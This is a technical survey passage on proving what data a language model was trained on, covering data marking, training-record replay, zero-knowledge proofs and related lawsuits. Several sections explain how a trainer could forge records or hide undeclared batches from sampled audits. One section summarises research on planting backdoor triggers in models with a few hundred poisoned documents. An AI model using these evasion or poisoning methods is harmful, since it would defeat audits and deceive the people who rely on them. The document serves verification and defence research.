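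Data owners can get much better evidence by marking their data before they publish it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site could attach a random nine-digit number to each article. If the model assigns the real number a higher probability than 99% of the alternatives, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, whatever else the model was trained on, because the number appears only in the article. Watermarking spreads a similar random signal through the wording itself. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports detecting 73.4% of models trained on marked data, with false alarms for 1% of clean models, at an injection rate of 10% and a model size of 7 billion parameters. That is a likelihood ratio of 73.4, compared with the invented ratio of 3 for a root that dishonest trainers fear to publish. A verifier who started at 50% would end up almost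 99% confident that the model had learned from the marked data. If D contains no marked documents, the exclusivity claim is then probably false.

### Testing for a hidden ancestor

A test of training order can sometimes expose starting weights that had already been trained on other data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, rely on the fact that models memorize recent training examples better than early ones. The developer of an open model knows the order of its training data. They measure the probability a suspect model assigns to each example and check whether the probabilities rise with position in that order. If the developer shuffled the data at random, a model from an unrelated run can match that order only by chance, even if it was trained on the same documents. The false alarm rate can therefore be computed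 exactly, which ordinary membership inference does not allow.

The test was tried on more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a match by chance was around one in a hundred million or less. A trainer who started from one of these models but claims to have started from random weights would probably fail the test.

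This test works only if someone has the data order of the true ancestor, so a private ancestor stays hidden. Liu and Sharma point out that such tests rarely detect documents added to a run, and that a model can show every sign of having been trained on the declared data in the declared order even if it was also trained on something extra. Memorisation tests on saved checkpoints are more sensitive, but they need a training record, which a bare root does not include.

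### Courts and insiders

Lawyers have so far had more success with documents than with any of these tests. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the 2025 case over training on books, the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, and considered no technical analysis of the model.

Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, can uncover data that no outside test would find. Authors have been suing the chipmaker Nvidia since March 2024 over books in its training data. *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a judge let the main claims go ahead, including some about models the authors could not yet identify. At that stage, they needed only a plausible allegation. *Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent* (Faisal, 2026) reports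 that they rewrote their complaint in November using internal documents that Nvidia handed over between April and July. They now allege that Nvidia downloaded books from several pirate libraries and shared 250 million pages with Adobe. Nvidia argues that training on books is fair use.

Discovery is also limited to the period the two sides agree to search, which in this case ended on 1 July 2024. PayAuthors' *NVIDIA says its lawyers disclosed a further download* (2026) describes a filing in which Nvidia acknowledges a download after that date and argues that it does not justify reopening the search. A dated root would help because it applies regardless of that period.

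Insiders know things that the company's lawyers may not. Meta admitted training on Books3 but said it did not believe it had obtained the collection through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset* (Van der Sar) reports that a former Meta researcher has since testified that he downloaded it that way. The rightsholders say he did so while working at Meta and later deleted his copy because of the litigation. Meta disputes the account. A root would not have settled this dispute, which is about where the data came from. The deletion is still relevant to roots, because nobody can open a commitment to a dataset that no longer exists.

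The suits against Adobe show what can go wrong with a supposedly clean corpus. They concern SlimLM, a family of small language models, not the image generator Firefly. Dataconomy's *adobe is sued for using pirated books to train ai* (2025) reports that Adobe has said it pre-trained SlimLM on SlimPajama-627B, a public dataset that Cerebras released in 2023. *Kleiner v Adobe* (2026), one of the complaints, alleges that SlimPajama is a cleaned and deduplicated copy of an earlier dataset, RedPajama, which contained Books3. On this account, the cleaning left the pirated books in. The complaint contrasts this with Adobe's "ethical AI" marketing, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kleiner v Adobe Inc*.

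None of this has led to a finding against Adobe. The company has filed its answer in the first suit, *Lyon v. Adobe*, and the same judge has taken on Kleiner's suit, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *lyon v adobe*. Two more suits are pending.

If Adobe had published a root for SlimPajama, the root would have been correct, and the claim "trained only on SlimPajama" might well have been true. The alleged fault is in D itself. The plaintiffs found it without testing the model, because Adobe had named the dataset and its origins were public. They would have learned less from a bare root than they did from the name. A later complaint, *Tanzer v Adobe Inc* (2026), alleges that Adobe also used books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. If that is true, and Adobe had claimed to use only SlimPajama for the model in question, the books would contradict the claim, and the root would prevent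 Adobe from adding them to the list.

### What makes a commitment worth more

A trainer who publishes only a root has made no claim about the training data that could turn out to be false. A signed exclusivity claim, stating that the model was trained only on the committed data, would be a first improvement. It should name the root, the number of documents, the starting weights and the model, and specify whether the outputs of other models count as outside data. If the claim is false, the trainer may face legal consequences beyond those for copying. In the United States, a customer whose contract contains the claim can sue for breach of warranty, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive marketing, and investors may sue over a misstatement that affected the share price. The suits described earlier are mostly about copying, so courts have largely not yet tested how to treat a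 false exclusivity claim. The sums at stake in copying cases are large enough to matter. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a judge has given final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books.

A named officer should sign the claim, because that person then has a reason to ask the engineers first and will find it harder to plead ignorance later. Shareholders have already sued individuals over training data. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a suit alleging that Apple's executives and directors knowingly used copyrighted material.

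The root also needs an independent timestamp. Without one, a trainer who learns of an embarrassing extraction result can publish a new root and claim it was the original.

A duty to open entries on demand is the most useful of all, provided it has a deadline and silence counts against the trainer. Without it, a trainer who has no membership path to show can cite confidentiality and say nothing. The duty has to include keeping the data. Opening entries on demand also lets the verifier check D itself. If they choose 300 documents at random and find no pirated ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the documents are pirated. In a dataset of a billion documents, nearly ten million could still be pirated. Resident auditors, who work inside the trainer's company, further raise the chance of exposure.

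These duties can backfire if honest trainers fear them as well. Suppose, in the invented example, that harsher terms cut the share of dishonest trainers who publish from 0.3 to 0.2, but also cut the share of honest ones from 0.9 to 0.6. The ratio is still 3, so publishing is no stronger as evidence of honesty than before. Honest trainers will mainly worry about false accusations, which is reasonable given current membership tests. The signed claim should therefore define in advance what counts as a contradiction, such as a match of at least 50 tokens that was not in the prompt and for which the trainer can show no source in D.

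## Replaying sampled steps of the recorded run

A verifier who has the trainer's record of the run can load a saved copy of the weights, run the next recorded steps on the recorded batches, and check whether the result matches the record. Replaying every step would confirm that the declared data and program lead from the starting weights to the final ones, but it would take about as much compute as the original training. In practice the verifier replays a sample, and how much that proves depends mainly on how many steps used undeclared data.

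### From training record to replay

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the kind of record that later systems build on. The trainer logs the examples in each batch, the settings, and a checkpoint every so many steps. To check the segment between two checkpoints, the verifier loads the first one, trains on the logged batches with the logged settings, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the second. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition that every entry in a valid record must meet:

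d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ and θᵢ₊₁ are consecutive recorded weights, xᵢ is the recorded data, g is the training rule, d measures distance, and ε is the tolerance. Suppose the record of the one-weight averaging model lists a weight of 2 after step 1, a weight of 6 after step 2, and 4 as the number read in step 2. Replaying step 2 gives 2 + (4 − 2)/2 = 3, which is far from the recorded 6, so the verifier rejects the record.

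A checkpoint has to contain more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, also saves the optimizer state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the random-number generator state and the position in the dataset. If any of these is missing, an honest replay can diverge from the record. The trainer must also commit to the whole record before anyone chooses the segments to check. Otherwise, the trainer could run only those segments honestly.

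A full checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 84 gigabytes, assuming four bytes per number and a common optimizer that keeps two running averages per parameter. Trainers therefore save checkpoints rarely, and a verifier who wants to check one step has to replay every step since the last checkpoint. Xia and colleagues planted three violations in a 100-step fine-tuning run of a 7-billion-parameter model, with a checkpoint every five steps (the saved state was small because they trained only an adapter). Their verifier drew ten steps at random. It accepted seven and rejected the eighth, where the trainer had reported an update of size zero but the replay gave 0.085. By then it had replayed 34 steps and used about 145 seconds, or 40% of the 363 seconds that training took.

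### Hardware noise

Honest replays often fail to match the recorded run exactly, because computers round, so a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ is 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 is 1. Different processors add in different orders, and the small differences carry over into later steps.

Honest replay doesn't reproduce a recorded checkpoint exactly, so verifiers usually accept any result within a set tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes setting the tolerance above the error from honest replay but far below the distance between the final weights of two full runs that differ only in their random choices. If the tolerance were close to that distance, a checkpoint from a different run could pass.

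Any tolerance gives a dishonest trainer some room to deviate. The distance compresses millions or billions of differences into one number, so several different checkpoints may fall within the tolerance, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) observes. A trainer can also push every segment slightly in the same direction, staying just inside the tolerance each time, so that the shifts add up.

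*OVIG* narrows this room by comparing gradients, the directions and sizes of change computed from the data, before the optimizer turns them into updates. It checks the whole distribution of differences, so an average does not hide a large change to a few weights. Its limits on these differences come from honest replays on ten GPUs, and under fixed settings fewer than 0.5% of honest checks failed. *OVIG* also tests an attacker who knows the limits and stays within them while trying to steer the model towards chosen answers. This attacker never succeeded against the protocol, but got past proof-of-learning in at least one setting. The protocol does not cover attacks on the optimizer state, or deviations too small to show up in the gradients.

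The alternative is to remove the noise. Xia and colleagues forced the processor to do its arithmetic in a fixed order. They replayed 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched to the last bit. Training at 7 billion parameters was 13% to 50% slower, depending on the length of the texts. Nearly all of the slowdown came from the fixed order, and hashing the state and saving the record added less than 1%. Exact replay also requires the same type of processor and the same software as the original run, which a client who audits one provider can arrange more easily than a regulator who audits ten.

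### More than one history for the same weights

If a record replays correctly, the run it describes could have produced the weights, but a different run may have produced them instead. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that many sequences of steps lead from the same start to the same end. They relied on the computation required to rule out forgeries, since by their analysis working backwards from finished weights takes at least as much computation as training. That suits the dispute they had in mind, in which someone steals a model and claims to have trained it, because the thief wants to avoid paying for training. A trainer who is hiding stolen data may be willing to do a second run to produce a clean record.

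Forgery also turned out to be cheaper than hoped. Attacks published in 2022 used conveniently chosen starting weights, or examples built to push the weights towards a target. The averaging model shows how the second kind works. If the weight is w and the trainer wants step t to move it to w′, the number to read is

x = w + t(w′ − w)

Suppose the real run trained on 2, 4 and 12 and ended at 6, and the trainer has not yet published a root. The trainer keeps the 2 and calculates the value that would move the model from 2 to 6 in step 2, which is 2 + 2 × (6 − 2) = 10. The trainer then commits to a dataset of 2 and 10, with a record that replays perfectly. For a real network, the trainer can get a similar effect by adding noise to genuine examples.

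Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a defence in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The trainer has to compute the random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the examples, and r is the 32-bit number that the trainer may choose. Public formulas turn s into the starting weights and the order of the data, so the verifier can recompute both. To craft an example that pushes the weights towards a target, the trainer has to know what the weights will be when the model trains on it. But those weights depend on s, which depends on every example, including the crafted one. Changing one bit of that example changes the starting weights and the order, so the trainer has to begin again.

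The defence does not protect the averaging model, because the model's result depends on neither the starting weight nor the order of the data. With any seed, 2 and 10 average to 6. Choi and colleagues point out the same weakness in linear models, where training reaches roughly the same weights from any start. For deep networks they argue, informally, that the trainer would have to try an infeasible number of seeds. Units within a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, and even ten units have 3.6 million possible orders. Each order gives different weights, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them. The argument assumes that these equivalent solutions lie far apart, which is not always true.

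A fine-tuned model doesn't start from random weights, so a derived seed protects only the data order. Choi and colleagues also exclude reinforcement learning, whose data the trainer cannot hash in advance. Nor does a derived seed stop a trainer from adding undeclared batches to the real run. The record is then false, and someone has to replay the affected segment to find out.

### An experiment with undeclared data

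Choi and colleagues tested how well a verifier could find such batches. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the 18,000-step run into 18 segments.

Their cheap test uses memorisation. For each sampled example, the verifier computes

memorisation = average loss on held-out examples − loss on this example

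where a lower loss means a better prediction. Memorisation peaks at the first checkpoint after the model reads an example and then fades. If a trainer invents a checkpoint, or skips much of the declared data, the peak is missing or weaker. The test also exposes a record that joins the start of one run to the end of another, because the second model has no trace of the segments before the join.

The verifier needs four sets of losses, each on a sample of 1% of the data, and evaluating the loss on an example takes about a third as much compute as training on it. The total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3% of the compute used for training.

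To test for undeclared data, the researchers added either 50% more web text or 5% of computer code from GitHub to one segment (the first, the tenth or the last). The memorisation test showed no difference, because the model had still learned all the declared examples and the verifier had no copy of the undeclared ones to test. Two other measurements revealed the addition. The weights had moved unusually far during that segment, and when the researchers retrained it on the declared data alone, the result was much further from the reported checkpoint than repeated honest runs were from each other.

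So the 1.3% figure excludes the check that confirmed the undeclared data. Retraining one segment means repeating 1/18 of the run, or 5.6%, and the verifier has to know which segment to retrain. The jump in the weights is a useful clue, but a trainer can suppress it by leaving out declared data equal in amount to the undeclared data they add, or perhaps by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while. The memorisation test may catch the omission if enough data is missing.

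Choi and colleagues state that their checks would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments and cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. Even the smallest addition in the experiment was 5 per cent of a segment, which is about 25 million tokens, or roughly the length of 180 novels.

### Fingerprints at every step

The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) avoids storing a checkpoint for every step and makes much finer sampling practical. At each step, a recording program on the trainer's machine logs hashes of the batch, along with sketches of the weights and hashes of the optimizer state from before and after the step. It then derives a random number from everything recorded so far and uses it to rerun the step with 1% probability. The trainer has to commit to the result before learning whether the step will be replayed.

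The replay compares the sketch of the weights, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. It uses the same hardware and compiled program as the original step, which avoids most rounding problems. The verifier later checks the signatures, the links between steps and the replay outcomes. These checks need an ordinary processor rather than a cluster of GPUs.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

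The verifier does not have to replay the steps, but has to trust the program that did. In the formal version of the protocol, a cryptographic proof can show that the recording program ran correctly. The fast version instead runs a program with scrambled code and hidden keys on a computer that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge, copy or alter this program. As a test, they asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to produce a valid record of a run with undeclared data, and it failed after eight hours. They describe this as a minimal exercise, not a full security audit. A trainer with millions of dollars at stake would have more time and could use stronger models.

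They also assume that the verifier has the complete starting state and that the trainer has hidden little in it that an inspection would miss. This lets the system handle fine-tuning, but the verifier needs separate evidence about where the starting weights came from.

Finally, each registered run gets one attempt, and abandoning it counts as failure. Without this rule, a trainer could restart whenever a replay hit an undeclared step. Liu and Sharma add that restarting is impractical, since at a 1% replay rate a trainer would need about 100 full runs to get one that passes. That estimate is too high when there are few undeclared steps. If a run has 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none is replayed, so the trainer needs fewer than three attempts on average. With ten, the trainer needs 1.1. The verifier should therefore make sure that the trainer registers every run before starting it.

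The trainer's disclosures determine what the finished record can certify. If the training data and procedure are open, the verifier can match the recorded batches to the committed dataset, which supports the exclusivity claim within the limits of the sampling. If only the weights are open, the verifier can still match the model to the record and look up passages they have copies of, although a paraphrase would have different hashes. The unmatched hashes could come from any data, so a regulator could not confirm the exclusivity claim from the weights alone.

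### How many undeclared steps a sample catches

Suppose the trainer used undeclared data in k steps, and each step has an independent probability p of being replayed. The trainer escapes only if every one of the k steps goes unchecked, so

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The formula assumes that replaying an undeclared step always exposes it. The last column below shows how much of the run the verifier would have to replay for a 95% chance of catching the trainer.

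| Undeclared steps | Chance of being caught when 1% of steps are replayed | Share to replay for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 4% | 53% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

The formula does not depend on the length of the run. Replaying 1% of a million-step run means replaying 10,000 steps, but a single undeclared step still has a 99% chance of going unnoticed, because the steps after it replay correctly.

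Replaying a fixed number of steps changes little. Xia and colleagues calculate that replaying 10 random steps out of 200 has a 5% chance of catching a run with one bad step, a 23% chance with five and a 41% chance with ten. Replaying longer segments doesn't help much either, since replaying one of 18 segments at random has a 1 in 18 chance of finding an addition confined to one of them. The same odds apply when a zero-knowledge proof replaces the replay.

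Whether a 1% sample is enough therefore depends on what the trainer wants from the undeclared data. Training on 100 million tokens of stolen text takes at least 204 steps at the batch size Choi and colleagues used, which gives at least an 87% chance of being caught. At 4 million tokens per batch, it takes only 25 steps, and the chance drops to 22%. Spreading the stolen text across more batches would make it easier to catch, so a careful trainer will concentrate it in as few batches as possible.

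### When a few hundred documents are enough

Some changes to a model need very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on web text that contained a small number of planted documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The 250 documents totalled about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and less than a fiftieth of the smallest addition in the GPT-2 experiment.

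Souly and colleagues considered an outsider who plants documents on the web, but a trainer could also train on such documents and leave them out of the committed dataset. If the 250 documents fall in 250 different steps, a 1% sample of steps has a 92% chance of catching the trainer. Packing them into fewer steps makes the trainer less likely to be caught, although there seems to be a limit. The researchers found that the model needed more planted examples in total when each batch contained more of them, and they suggest that the model needs several steps on such data to learn the behaviour.

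That number of steps can be small. In another experiment, they trained checkpoints of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters on batches made up entirely of planted text, to make the model switch from English to German after a trigger. Four batches produced a strong effect, whether the model had already been trained on 35,000 clean batches or 142,000, out of 143,000 in the full run. With four undeclared steps, the trainer has a 96% chance of escaping a 1% sample.

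Later training on clean data weakened the effect slowly. After five planted batches near the end of the run, the behaviour faded over the remaining thousand or so clean batches but did not disappear. A short fine-tuning phase aimed at the behaviour almost eliminated it in Pythia. This helps somewhat if an outsider planted the documents, but a dishonest trainer controls the schedule and can put the undeclared batches after any such phase.

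Liu and Sharma refer to this work and report that their system detects data substitution with near certainty at any amount large enough to matter. In their tests, however, they spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, which gives the sampling many chances. Their theorem on undeclared steps does not improve the odds when the data are concentrated. Leaving out a negligible term for broken cryptography, it gives

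P(accepted) ≤ [max(1 − p·g/n, 1 − p)]ᵏ

where n is the number of weights and g is a lower limit on how many weights a trainer has to alter to keep the sketch unchanged. Since g cannot exceed n, the first term in the brackets is never smaller than the second. At a 1% replay rate, the bound is therefore never better than 0.99ᵏ, the result of simple sampling.

In the worst case, with a billion weights and g = 100, the theorem guarantees only a one-in-a-billion chance of catching a single bad step. This case assumes the trainer alters the weights but leaves both the sketch and the optimizer state intact, so that only the one randomly chosen weight could reveal the change. An ordinary step on undeclared data would also change the optimizer state, which the replay compares in full. For such steps, the realistic chance of missing all k is 0.99ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one of four is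 still only about 4%.

A verifier might do better by first replaying steps that seem suspicious. Jia and colleagues suggested replaying the largest updates. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by changes in the loss and by the size of the update, and replayed more of the high-ranked steps. In their 200-step runs, the top 15% of the ranking contained 9 of 15 steps in which the trainer had secretly quadrupled the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 in which the trainer had skipped the update. For the same chance of hitting a bad step, the ranking cut audit time by 49% to 67% when it worked and raised it by 38% when it did not. They did not test the ranking on undeclared data. A batch of stolen articles that replaces a batch of licensed ones could look ordinary, so some replays should always be random.

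When the motive is money, a small chance of being caught can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. In *OVIG*, the provider puts down a deposit and loses it if a replay fails. With a 4% chance of being caught, the deposit has to be more than 24 times what the provider stands to gain. That may be workable for a fine-tuning contract worth a few thousand dollars. For a backdoor in a widely used model, nobody can say what the gain would be, and the verifier would have to replay about half of the run to have a 95% chance of finding four undeclared steps.

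## Proving every training step in zero knowledge

Whoever replays training steps needs the data, and a small sample of steps can easily miss four undeclared batches. A proof of training avoids both problems. It is a zero-knowledge proof that given weights resulted from running a stated procedure on a committed dataset, and it covers every step without revealing the data or the weights. However, proving a step takes far longer than running it.

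### Turning training into equations

The trainer first commits to the dataset D and the starting weights, and fixes the program. The trainer must then express the training as equations over a finite field, usually the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some large prime p. Sums and products wrap around at p, so p − 2 represents −2.

Weights are fractions, so the trainer stores them as whole numbers at a fixed scale. At a scale of 16,384, the default in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the number 0.1 becomes 1,638. Multiplying two such numbers also multiplies their scales, so the trainer must divide and round after each multiplication. Field arithmetic has no rounding operation, which is one reason proofs of training are slow.

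The one-weight model shows what the equations look like. Its rule changes w to w + (x − w)/t, and multiplying by t removes the division:

t × (w′ − w) = x − w

The trainer commits to w, w′ and x and proves that they satisfy this equation. The honest second step satisfies it, since 2 × (3 − 2) = 4 − 2, but so does the undeclared third step, since 3 × (6 − 3) = 12 − 3. The proof therefore only shows that the trainer did the arithmetic correctly on some number. To exclude the 12, the trainer must also prove that they know a membership path from x to the published root, which they can do without revealing x or the path.

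Each training step of a neural network needs the same kind of proof for three larger calculations. The forward pass computes the model's predictions, the backward pass works out how each weight contributed to the error, and the update changes the weights. The proof has to account for every intermediate number. Xia and colleagues note in their November 2026 survey of proof costs that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

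### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

Most of the arithmetic in the forward and backward passes is matrix multiplication. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier check a product without redoing it. Suppose the trainer claims that A times B is C:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

The verifier checks a random mixture of the entries of C instead of checking each entry separately. To do this, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2. Using the 3 to mix the rows of A in the proportions 1 − 3 and 3 gives −2 × (1, 2) + 3 × (3, 4) = (7, 8). Using the 2 to mix the columns of B in the proportions 1 − 2 and 2 gives −1 × (5, 7) + 2 × (6, 8) = (7, 9). Mixing the rows and columns of C in the same proportions gives 121. If C is correct, this result must equal 7 × 7 + 8 × 9, which is also 121.

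For matrices with 4,096 columns, that last sum would have 4,096 terms. Sumcheck halves the number of terms in each round, so it needs 12 rounds. The small example needs one. The trainer sends a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 are the two terms of the sum:

g(w) = (7 + w)(7 + 2w) = 49 + 21w + 2w²

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121, then picks another random number, say 5, and computes g(5) = 204. The trainer must then show that the committed matrices give the same value at that point. They use a polynomial commitment, which lets them prove the value of a chosen weighted sum of the committed numbers without revealing the numbers. Matrix A gives 7 + 5 = 12, matrix B gives 7 + 2 × 5 = 17, and 12 × 17 = 204.

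Suppose the trainer had claimed 51 instead of 50 in the last entry of C. The mixture would be 127, so the trainer would need a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 127, such as 52 + 21w + 2w². At 5 this gives 207, but the matrices still give 204. Two different quadratic polynomials agree on at most two points, so the false claim goes undetected only if the verifier happens to pick one of those points out of the roughly 2^254 numbers in a typical field.

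The mixtures, such as 12 and 17, reveal a little about the matrices, so zero-knowledge versions of sumcheck hide them too. Usually, the trainer replaces the live verifier by computing each "random" number as a hash of everything committed so far, and can then publish the proof for anyone to check.

### Looking up everything else in tables

Some operations in a neural network are awkward to write as sums and products. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The trainer can prove such operations with a public table of every permitted input-output pair. In the table below, a random multiplier, here 10, combines each pair into a single code.

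| Input x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Code x + 10y | −2 | −1 | 0 | 11 | 22 |

If the run applied ReLU to −2, 1 and 1, the codes are −2, 11 and 11. To show that all three are in the table, the trainer proves this equation for a random number β:

1/(β − 2) + 1/(β + 11) + 1/(β + 11) = 1/(β − 2) + 2/(β + 11)

The left side has one term for each use, and the right side has one term for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the run used it. Both are sums, so sumcheck can verify them. If the trainer had claimed that ReLU turns −2 into 5, the code would be 48. The left side would then contain 1/(β + 48), which no combination of table entries can match except at a few values of β. The trainer must not know the multiplier before committing to the pairs. A trainer who knew it was 10 could submit the false pair −9 and 2, which also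 has the code 11.

Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, uses exponentials of numbers with a very wide range, so a single lookup table for it would be large and require a lot of computation. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), since renamed VeriLoRA, splits each input into five digits. Each digit then needs a table of only 65,536 entries.

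*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) handles ReLU without a table. The trainer commits to the absolute value z of each input and to a sign s, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The input must equal z × (2s − 1) and the output must equal z × s. For an input of −2, z is 2 and s is 0, so the output is 0. The backward pass can use the same sign, because ReLU passes the gradient on where the input was positive and blocks it elsewhere.

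### Joining the steps into one proof

If every step has its own proof, the verifier's work grows with the length of the run. Kaizen, the system presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), avoids this. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the trainer can write it as equations too. The proof for step 2 then shows that step 2 is correct and that the proof for step 1 passed its check. Each later proof does the same for its own step and the proof before it. The size of the final proof does not depend on the number of steps (*Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, a 2023 survey extended in later versions).

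*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* instead merges the proofs in pairs, much as a Merkle tree merges hashes. Different machines can work on different pairs. Merging 10,000 step proofs on four GPUs took 8.7 minutes.

With the hashes from the exclusivity claim (A for the starting state, B for the program, C for the dataset and E for the final weights), the finished proof establishes that the trainer knows a dataset D, weights θ, optimizer states s and batches d such that:

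```
(θ₀, s₀) has hash A
D has Merkle root C
each batch dᵢ contains the examples of D that program B and the seed select for step i
(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) for every step i from 0 to T − 1
θ_T has hash E
```

Proving every step rules out an extra batch, an altered batch, or an undeclared phase in the middle or at the end of the run. The verifier still has to check the starting state, the contents of D, the program and the seed, because the proof is valid for whatever the trainer declared them to be. A provider can also serve customers a different model from the one in the proof.

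### What the systems have achieved

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), Garg, Goel and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple model that makes yes-or-no predictions from a weighted sum. The dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 gigabytes. Training took about 1 second, or 11.5 seconds in the larger finite field the proof requires. The proof took 518 seconds plus 3,690 seconds of checks on the data, about 70 minutes in total, not counting a preparatory phase they did not time. The trainer can reuse the data checks when proving another model on the same data. Verification took about 27 seconds. An earlier attempt at a linear model with a general-purpose proof system had run out of memory at 2,000 data points.

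Most of that overhead comes from secrecy. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that training and auditing together took 7 seconds on the same logistic regression task with a replay method. The method requires a trusted auditor who sees the data.

Proofs for neural networks appeared in the same year. The first version of zkDL, described in an abstract posted by IACR (2023), the cryptology research association, proved each training step in less than a minute for a network with 16 layers and 200 million parameters. Sun and colleagues later reported less than a second per step for a network with 8 layers and 10 million parameters, using 64 images per batch. They gained much of this speed by stacking similar matrix products from different layers and steps and proving them together. The trainer can do this because all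 the intermediate values are known once the run is over, so the proof does not have to follow the order of training.

Kaizen took 15 minutes to prove each training step for a simplified version of the image model VGG-11, with 10 million parameters and 16 images per batch. But the verifier can check the whole run in about 130 milliseconds, however many steps it has.

VeriLoRA applied these methods to language models. It proves training steps of LoRA, a common kind of adapter fine-tuning. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, Liao and colleagues report that each step took 122 to 249 seconds to prove and 1.9 to 3.7 seconds to verify. Committing took another 156 to 554 seconds, though the commitment to the base model can be reused for every step because that model doesn't change. Each step used a batch of only one example.

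VeriLoRA alone does not support the exclusivity claim. In its protocol, the trainer draws a batch from the dataset, then proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. The protocol lists no proof of how the batch was drawn. A trainer could therefore feed in a stolen document and still produce a valid proof, just as the undeclared 12 satisfied the update equation of the one-weight model.

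*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* adds a check that the training examples come from the committed dataset. The trainer proves that every example has a membership path to the published root, and the hash of the weights after each step must match the hash before the next. The verifier can recompute the batches from a public seed. The trainer can instead keep the choice of examples private, which adds about 6% to proving time. However, the random number behind that choice is then private too, so the trainer could try many numbers before settling on one. On texts of 2,048 tokens, proving a step took 16.8 seconds with a small adapter and 31.2 seconds with one twice as large. Checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds.

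These times look much shorter than VeriLoRA's, but we can't compare them fairly without the size of the base model, which Xia and colleagues list as not reported. The complexity formula is also puzzling because it grows with the size of the adapter and the length of the text but has no term for the base model's weights, even though the protocol has to multiply by them to compute the adapter's gradients. A verifier offered such a proof should ask how it covers those multiplications.

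Proofs of training are already practical for very small models. Sharma needed about 3 seconds to prove one step of a regression on credit-card data, with 23 features and up to 256 examples per batch, and about half a second to verify the proof.

### The cost of a whole run

Each total in the table is the reported time per step multiplied by the number of steps in a run. The totals exclude the time for commitments and for merging proofs.

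| System and model | Proving time per step | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA, 13 billion parameters | 249 seconds | 1,000 | 69 hours |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, larger adapter | 31.2 seconds | 10,000 | 87 hours |
| Kaizen, 10 million parameters | 15 minutes | 10,000 | 104 days |

The VeriLoRA run in the table would cover only 1,000 examples, because each step uses one. Proving fine-tuning on 200,000 examples would take 576 days on one GPU. The trainer can prove the steps in parallel, so 100 GPUs would finish in about six days. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $28,000. A hospital that sells a diagnostic model might well pay that to show it used only consenting patients' records. Kaizen's chain of proofs is harder to parallelize, because each proof includes a check of the previous one.

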